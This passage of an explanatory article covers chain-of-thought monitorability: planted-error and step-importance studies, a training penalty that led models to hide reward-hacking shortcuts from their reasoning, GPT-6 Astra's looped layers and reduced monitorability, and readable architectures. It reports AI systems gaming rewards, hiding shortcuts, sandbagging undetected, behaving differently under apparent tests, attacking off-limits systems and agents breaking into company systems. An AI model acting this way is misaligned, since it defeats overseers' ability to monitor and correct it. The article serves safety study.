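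DeepSeek's model had learned from a reasoning model, and planted mistakes misled it much less often. Jia and Mu think this kind of training makes models check their steps more. If so, how much the written reasoning matters depends on more than difficulty, and results from ordinary models may not apply to reasoning models.

The scoring also affected these numbers. When people checked a sample of Gemma's supposedly wrong answers to the hard problems, they found that in 40% of them the model had ignored the mistake and the automatic scoring had misread its answer. In a random sample, the rate of wrong answers on the hard problems was 44% by the original scoring but 24% by human judgment. The lower rate is still above the 15% for exam questions and 0% for school problems, so the trend holds. The distinction between correcting a mistake and ignoring it is much less reliable, because the share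 of unharmed answers counted as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions to the judge.

On easy problems, then, an error in the reasoning is little evidence that the answer is wrong, and flawless reasoning reveals little about how the model reached its answer. The text matters more on hard problems, which supports METR. But Jia and Mu tested only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes what happens inside the network. A model could depend on the text even if the text omits some of what led to the answer. Difficulty also depends on the model, so a problem that one model can't solve without written reasoning may be easy for its successor.

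### Which steps change the answer?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, looked at individual steps without planting anything. They defined the importance of a step as

importance = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before the step)

To estimate these probabilities, they cut off the reasoning at each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They mainly used small Qwen3 models and maths problems ranging from school to competition level.

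In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Although the two sentences look equally important, only the second changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. It raised that chance from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a sign error.

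Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps written by the smallest model, with its long reasoning mode switched off, met this standard. Responses to harder problems were more likely to contain at least one such step, and almost every response to difficult competition problems did. This agrees with Jia and Mu's result, although the methods are quite different.

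The researchers then asked other language models to find the consequential steps by reading the text. The best of them did better than chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained specifically for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right. Du and colleagues point out that wrong responses often include a step that is easy to spot because, at the end, the model states an answer that its reasoning hadn't led to.

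The study didn't test people, who might be better at this than language models. But if trained models can't find the important steps, a person skimming hundreds of steps is unlikely to find them either. METR's results don't solve this problem with using the text as an explanation, because a text can contain enough information to reveal that a model used a clue without showing the reader which steps produced the answer.

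Du and colleagues also used their measure to test the effect of a hint. They gave the smallest model, this time with long reasoning switched on, 100 stories about people who most readers thought had behaved badly, with and without a hint that the person was *not* in the wrong. The model sided with the person 37% of the time without the hint and 95% with it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, so with the hint, the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began.

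This is good independent support for METR's complaint about simple hints. Such hints test written reasoning where the model needs it least, so a low mention rate can't be extended to hard problems. The low rates still matter because people often ask chatbots easy questions and mention their own opinion. The chatbot may then give reasoning that justifies a conclusion their opinion had already determined.

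A low importance score doesn't prove that a step was unnecessary. If a model would always write 3 × 4 = 12 at some point, cutting off the text just before that step changes nothing, because the model writes it again. The score is close to zero even though the answer depends on the multiplication.

### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also change how much written reasoning reveals, sometimes unintentionally. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for its final answer, and the model may learn to earn the reward by a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models in a way that made them exploit hints more, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The training neither penalised nor rewarded mentioning them.

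In October 2026 Google described what happened when a penalty did apply to the text. In a small training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts had accidentally covered the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these changes over the course of the run:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
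| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, though a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working very well. About 11 of the first 100 went unmentioned in the reasoning, compared with about 46 of the later 126.

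The penalty could not distinguish a model that had stopped taking shortcuts from one that had stopped writing about them, so training encouraged both. In this run, the text changed but the behaviour did not improve. Reward models have the same weakness when they score a chatbot's explanations.

The accident affected only one small run, which Google did not use for any production model. In a similar run after Google had excluded the reasoning from the penalty, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop, rather than training in general. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

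A drawback of that policy is that unpolished reasoning can be rambling, embarrassing or offensive, which gives a company that shows it to customers a motive to clean it up. One option is to train only the final answer that users see and leave the reasoning as it is. But the final answer may then give different reasons from the ones in the model's reasoning, as with the catheter question.

Another option is to reward accurate explanations. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes training models so that their descriptions of themselves match what they do across many related inputs. For example, a model might write that it chose C on medical grounds and would have done so without the professor's hint. The developer could ask the question again without the hint and reward the explanation only if the answer was still C. This method has not yet been shown to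 solve the problem, and checking each claim takes at least one extra run of the model. It also works only for causes that the developer can think of and remove from the question.

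## GPT-6 Astra, and language models built to be readable

A language model's need to write down its reasoning depends partly on how much it can work out in a single pass through its layers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its design reportedly fits more computation into each pass, so the model may need to write down less. Other researchers have taken the opposite approach and built language models whose internal workings people can read.

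### Running the same layers twice

An ordinary language model runs through its layers once for each token. A model with *recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer, passes the output of the first run through some or all of the layers again before the model produces the token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. It runs through its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers of processing, but the model only has to store weights for 22.

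Suppose a model has a list of who reports to whom in a large company, and has to find the person 24 steps above a certain employee. If it can follow three steps in one pass, it has to write a name after every three steps, which makes eight names including the answer. If looping lets it follow six steps in one pass, it reaches the same answer after writing only four names, so someone reading its notes sees fewer of the intermediate steps.

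Looping saves memory because the model stores each layer once and uses it twice. It still takes about as much computation per token as a model with 44 separate layers. A fair test therefore compares a looped model with an ordinary one that uses the same resources. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, that matched the two kinds of model on computation per token, size and memory for earlier text. *SMELT* estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

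More loops are not always better. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two because further passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. The benefit also depends on the task. In a 3.5-billion-parameter model that could loop up to 64 times, scores on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while scores on school maths and programming improved with more. Another study found that looping hardly changed how much information a model could store but improved its results on multi-step maths problems. This fits the company example, where the model already has all the facts and only needs more steps to combine them.

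### What The Information reported and what OpenAI confirmed

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make the model reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had identified the technique to The Information as recurrent depth. Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of in words. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis from the next day, says The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the written reasoning legible.

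Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. In his published words, he did not say whether Astra uses looping. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which would confirm that it does. Raschka thinks Astra very probably uses looping, but points out that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it and that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

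OpenAI has confirmed the concern that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a "substantial decrease" in how much the model's written reasoning reveals. No one has yet shown that this decrease is connected to looping.

### What Astra can do

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

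| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar interactive puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Scientific work at a command line (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Other work at a command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
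| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a mix of tests | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The gains range from very large to almost none. Sol's scores on some tests left little room for improvement, but that can't explain the tiny gain on the mixed index. Astra also completed computer-use tasks faster, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with 75 for Sol.

OpenAI has not published a comparison between Astra and an otherwise identical model without looping, so these scores don't measure how much looping contributed. Raschka attributes most of the improvement to better training methods and data. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much of the gain OpenAI would have lost by keeping the reasoning as easy to monitor as Sol's.

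### How much less the reasoning reveals

OpenAI used tests from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Astra performs a task, and a second language model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, for example, the researchers add a hint to the task, and the monitor has to tell whether it changed the answer. The score is

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

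A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. Multiplying the two shares prevents a monitor from getting a good score by flagging everything.

The monitor read only the written reasoning in one version of the tests, only the actions and final answers in another, and everything in a third. When it read only the reasoning, it scored lower for Astra than for Sol at most text lengths. It also generally scored lower for Astra when it read everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice. When it read only the actions and final answers, it scored higher for Astra.

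Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote little or no reasoning more often. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much, but not all, of the gap disappeared. In a test with health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on apparently independent grounds, the same failure as in the experiments with planted hints. Astra's final answers did acknowledge the patient's opinion more often than Sol's, so a user could learn about its influence even when a monitor reading the reasoning could not.

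Astra has also become much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When its reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers this undesirable because a model that can change how it writes its reasoning on request may be able to do so for other purposes, which makes the text weaker evidence. So far OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for a complex task. The text therefore seems to lose the most value as evidence on tasks that require little or no written reasoning, but Astra can do more of those than earlier models.

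OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that it was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from the company's own programmers, an automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. This is encouraging, but if the monitor relied partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning was less informative. Another test avoided this problem by checking the models' actions. It gave them very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and recorded whether they attacked a system that was off limits. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test more often than Sol's in the programming simulation (9.6% of cases against 2.8%), so Astra may behave differently when a situation doesn't look like a test.

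OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, can deliberately underperform in a test without a monitor noticing. This matters for safety research because, as OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, it would be hard to tell from the model's actions alone whether poor work came from lack of ability or from holding back. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found no sabotage of safety research in its own simulations and very few refusals to help.

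### Is looping to blame?

OpenAI's researchers say no. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at the company, called the decline a by-product of models becoming more intelligent. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, gives three causes:

- Models increasingly mix reasoning with using tools and with talking to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise much of this communication, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure.
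- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it.
- Better training on text makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

Raschka agrees that shorter reasoning is mostly a side effect of ability, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger Sol to reach similar results, and nobody concluded that Sol was much less interpretable.

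This is a good argument against treating every short text as suspicious. But if a model didn't write down some evidence, a monitor would find it just as hard to recover whether the model left it out because it was clever or because it looped. OpenAI's denial is also narrower than it sounds. The system card rules out architecture, with some confidence, as the cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but not as a cause of its greater ability to solve problems without writing. It also reports that the two changes are correlated.

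Redwood Research is a non-profit group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Its paper *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

Even doubling the number of layers might matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites earlier experiments in which about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the *no-CoT time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete without written reasoning. If that relationship held, twice as many layers would make the horizon about six times as long. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the horizon may have grown about tenfold with Astra. But the researchers behind the 1.3 figure are not very confident in it, and repeating old layers probably helps less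 than adding new ones.

Pachocki also chose GPT-4 for his comparison, rather than Sol. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. If Sol and Astra had the same depth, looping could hardly explain the decline. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the depths of both models.

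### A dial that OpenAI could turn up

Before Pachocki's reply, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He welcomed the information about depth but wanted more, because the number of loops could be an adjustable setting that OpenAI had merely kept low. He asked whether the company could easily run Astra with many more loops, whether the model's ability to reason without writing had grown unusually fast, and whether the design made it natural to add depth in future models. Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, and others feared that OpenAI had started a race towards models with more and more loops. Several experts told Fortune that the precedent worried them more than Astra itself.

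A developer may be able to train a looped model with only a few loops, which takes less compute, and then run it with many. At least one research model has done this successfully. Ordinary layers can't be added after training, so a developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to include the extra layers throughout training. Competitors could therefore put OpenAI under pressure to use more loops, even if it began cautiously.

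Published models give some reason to doubt that this will happen. The one with the most loops had 3.5 billion parameters and used an average of 32 loops during training. A later model called Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest looped model with a published design as of July 2026, used two. A small number of loops may be the best use of computing power. But Loopie has only 20 billion parameters, and the best number of loops for a model like Astra could be different.

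People also disagree about how much depth is too much. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, argues that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low, and that a model which performs hundreds of layers of computation between words is not safe just because it eventually writes a word. Redwood Research treats depth as an imperfect but useful measure, because anyone who knows a model's design can calculate it before training. Its *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. For an ordinary model it is roughly

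depth = layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

Width is the number of values the model keeps for each token, and length is the number of tokens it can read at once. For an imaginary model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072, each layer counts for 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps:

| Design | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 5,160 steps |
| 60 layers, run twice | 10,320 steps |
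| 120 separate layers, run once | 10,320 steps |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 rounds of reasoning in numbers instead of words | 5,160,000 steps |

By this measure, looping twice is no worse than having twice as many layers, and both are far from a model that does all its reasoning in numbers rather than text. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps. But Redwood Research says depth has grown so slowly in ordinary models that doubling it equals years of normal growth.

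Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the depth of all their strongest models, including internal prototypes, and to let outsiders verify the figures. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. The outsiders might not need to see the designs, since they could interview employees and give them a way to flag false figures. This would answer some of Greenblatt's questions without revealing many trade secrets.

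### What developers had asked of each other

Pachocki, Greenblatt and Shlegeris had agreed with one another a year earlier, when all three co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The paper describes written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity to notice when a model intends to misbehave. It asks developers to measure how well monitoring works and to weigh any loss of monitorability when they decide how to train and build their models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for AI developers turns this kind of reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

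The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, later gave more specific advice. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends, "all else equal", designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until other methods give similar insight. That condition leaves companies plenty of room to adopt looping, because a company that does so presumably expects other benefits from it.

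OpenAI has done part of what the joint paper recommended: it measured the decline and published it prominently, although the results were unwelcome. But outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI weighed the loss properly, because they don't know what it gained in return. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and in the system card the company promises not to accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. OpenAI doesn't define that limit, as Gizmodo points out, so nobody can yet hold the company to it.

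O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, make a legal case against giving up readable reasoning. They argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making models more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise them. Their opening example is from summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that reading the agents' written reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

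That incident is strong evidence for keeping the reasoning readable, even though readable text is not always faithful. Investigators don't have to trust the text completely, because they can compare it with records of what the agents did. If an agent writes nothing, investigators have only its actions, and telling an accident from a plan becomes much harder. The company may then not know what to fix, though it can still be liable for the damage.

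Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI might get models to write more, or might monitor the network's internal numbers along with the text (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Monitoring would be easier if people could understand those numbers.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another group at OpenAI had tried to build a language model whose internal workings people can follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained networks in which almost all the connections are zero. Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, so even if researchers find out what one neuron responds to, they can't trace everything it affects. By contrast, researchers who use sparse autoencoders try to extract readable features from an ordinary network after training.

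After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one connection in 1,000 remains. Because each neuron can send its output to only a few places, the network tends to represent a concept with a single neuron instead of spreading it over many.

The researchers then looked for the *circuit* behind each of several simple tasks, meaning the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. They froze as many neurons as possible at their average values and checked whether the model still succeeded. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

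1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. A later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
3. The model writes the matching mark.

The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the model failed when they removed the circuit's few connections. These tests are much better evidence of faithfulness than a convincing description, because they check whether the model depends on the parts in the explanation. Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes.

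Averaged over the tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because today's chips generally take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Better hardware and software could reduce the difference.

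Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections, and commercial models have many billions. The tasks tested were also very simple. A circuit for giving medical advice might be too large to read even if every connection in it were clear. The researchers therefore suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones, for example by training a sparse model alongside an existing model and linking their internal numbers. They report only early results for this approach, which would again require checking whether the readable model is faithful to the one in use.

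### A language model that works through named concepts

Guide Labs, a start-up, accepts less complete readability at a much lower cost. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, led the study showing that some heat maps hardly changed when researchers scrambled the network. In February 2026 the company released Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that sends most of the information behind each prediction through a layer of concepts.

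The model has about 33,000 *known* concepts, which Guide Labs defined and taught it with labelled text, and about 100,000 *discovered* concepts, which it found during training. Whatever doesn't fit either group goes into a remainder. The model then gives each possible next word a score by simple addition:

score of a word = Σ (strength of each concept × that concept's weight for the word) + remainder

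Suppose the model is scoring the word "dose". The concept "medicine" has a strength of 2.0 and a weight of 0.9, so it contributes 1.8. "Measurement" has a strength of 1.0 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 0.5. The remainder adds 0.2, for a total score of 2.5. Switching off "medicine" lowers the score to 0.7, and the model will probably output another word. As with the asthma curve in the pneumonia model, the owner can see a contribution and remove it without retraining.

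Guide Labs reports that more than 84% of the contribution to Steerling-8B's predictions on new text comes from concepts. It also reports that the model has a higher average score on standard tests than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, two ordinary models of similar size, and comes close to models trained on two to seven times as much text. Adebayo has estimated that it is about 90% as capable as existing models.

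These results suggest that a language model can still work reasonably well with a concept layer, but they don't isolate the layer's effect on performance. Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B date from 2023, and developers have since become much better at choosing training text, which may have helped Steerling-8B in the comparison. Models that beat Steerling-8B may do so because they were trained on more text, not because they lack a concept layer. Isolating the layer's effect would require comparing two models with the same data, size and training, one with the layer and one without.

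The explanation is also partial, as with ProtoPNet, the image network that compares patches of an X-ray with prototypes. The final addition is exact, but an ordinary black-box network decides how strongly each concept is present. A reader can learn that "medicine" raised the score of "dose", but not why the network detected medicine. Most of the concepts are discovered, so someone has to work out what they mean and may name them wrongly. The remainder could also contain the influence an auditor is looking for.

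### What readability costs in a language model

The cost depends mainly on what people want to read:

| What people can read | Design | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| The steps a model writes between passes | Ordinary layers instead of looped ones | 7% to 22% more training computation |
| The concepts behind each word | Steerling-8B | Perhaps a tenth of the model's ability, or less |
| The connections that carry out a task | Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |

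The first figure is calculated from the *SMELT* result. If looped models need 6.8% to 18% less computation, ordinary ones need 7% to 22% more. That would be a large sum for a company like OpenAI, but small compared with the other consequences of being unable to read a model's reasoning. However, the figure covers only models with up to 54 billion parameters that loop their middle layers twice, and it is based on how well they predict text, not how well they work as agents. It also assumes that looping makes the reasoning less readable. If Pachocki is right that models write less simply because they are getting smarter, avoiding loops would not restore the missing text. Developers would have to train models to write more than they need, which would slow every answer, or accept less capable models. Nobody has published a measurement of how much speed or capability a model like Astra would lose.

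The second figure is the least certain because it relies on a company's estimate for its own product. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B as a base model, before the training that turns a language model into a chatbot or a reasoning model. That training could move information out of the named concepts and into the remainder, or change what a concept means while its label stays the same. To find out, Guide Labs would have to repeat its concept tests after each stage of training and compare the results with those of an ordinary model put through the same stages.
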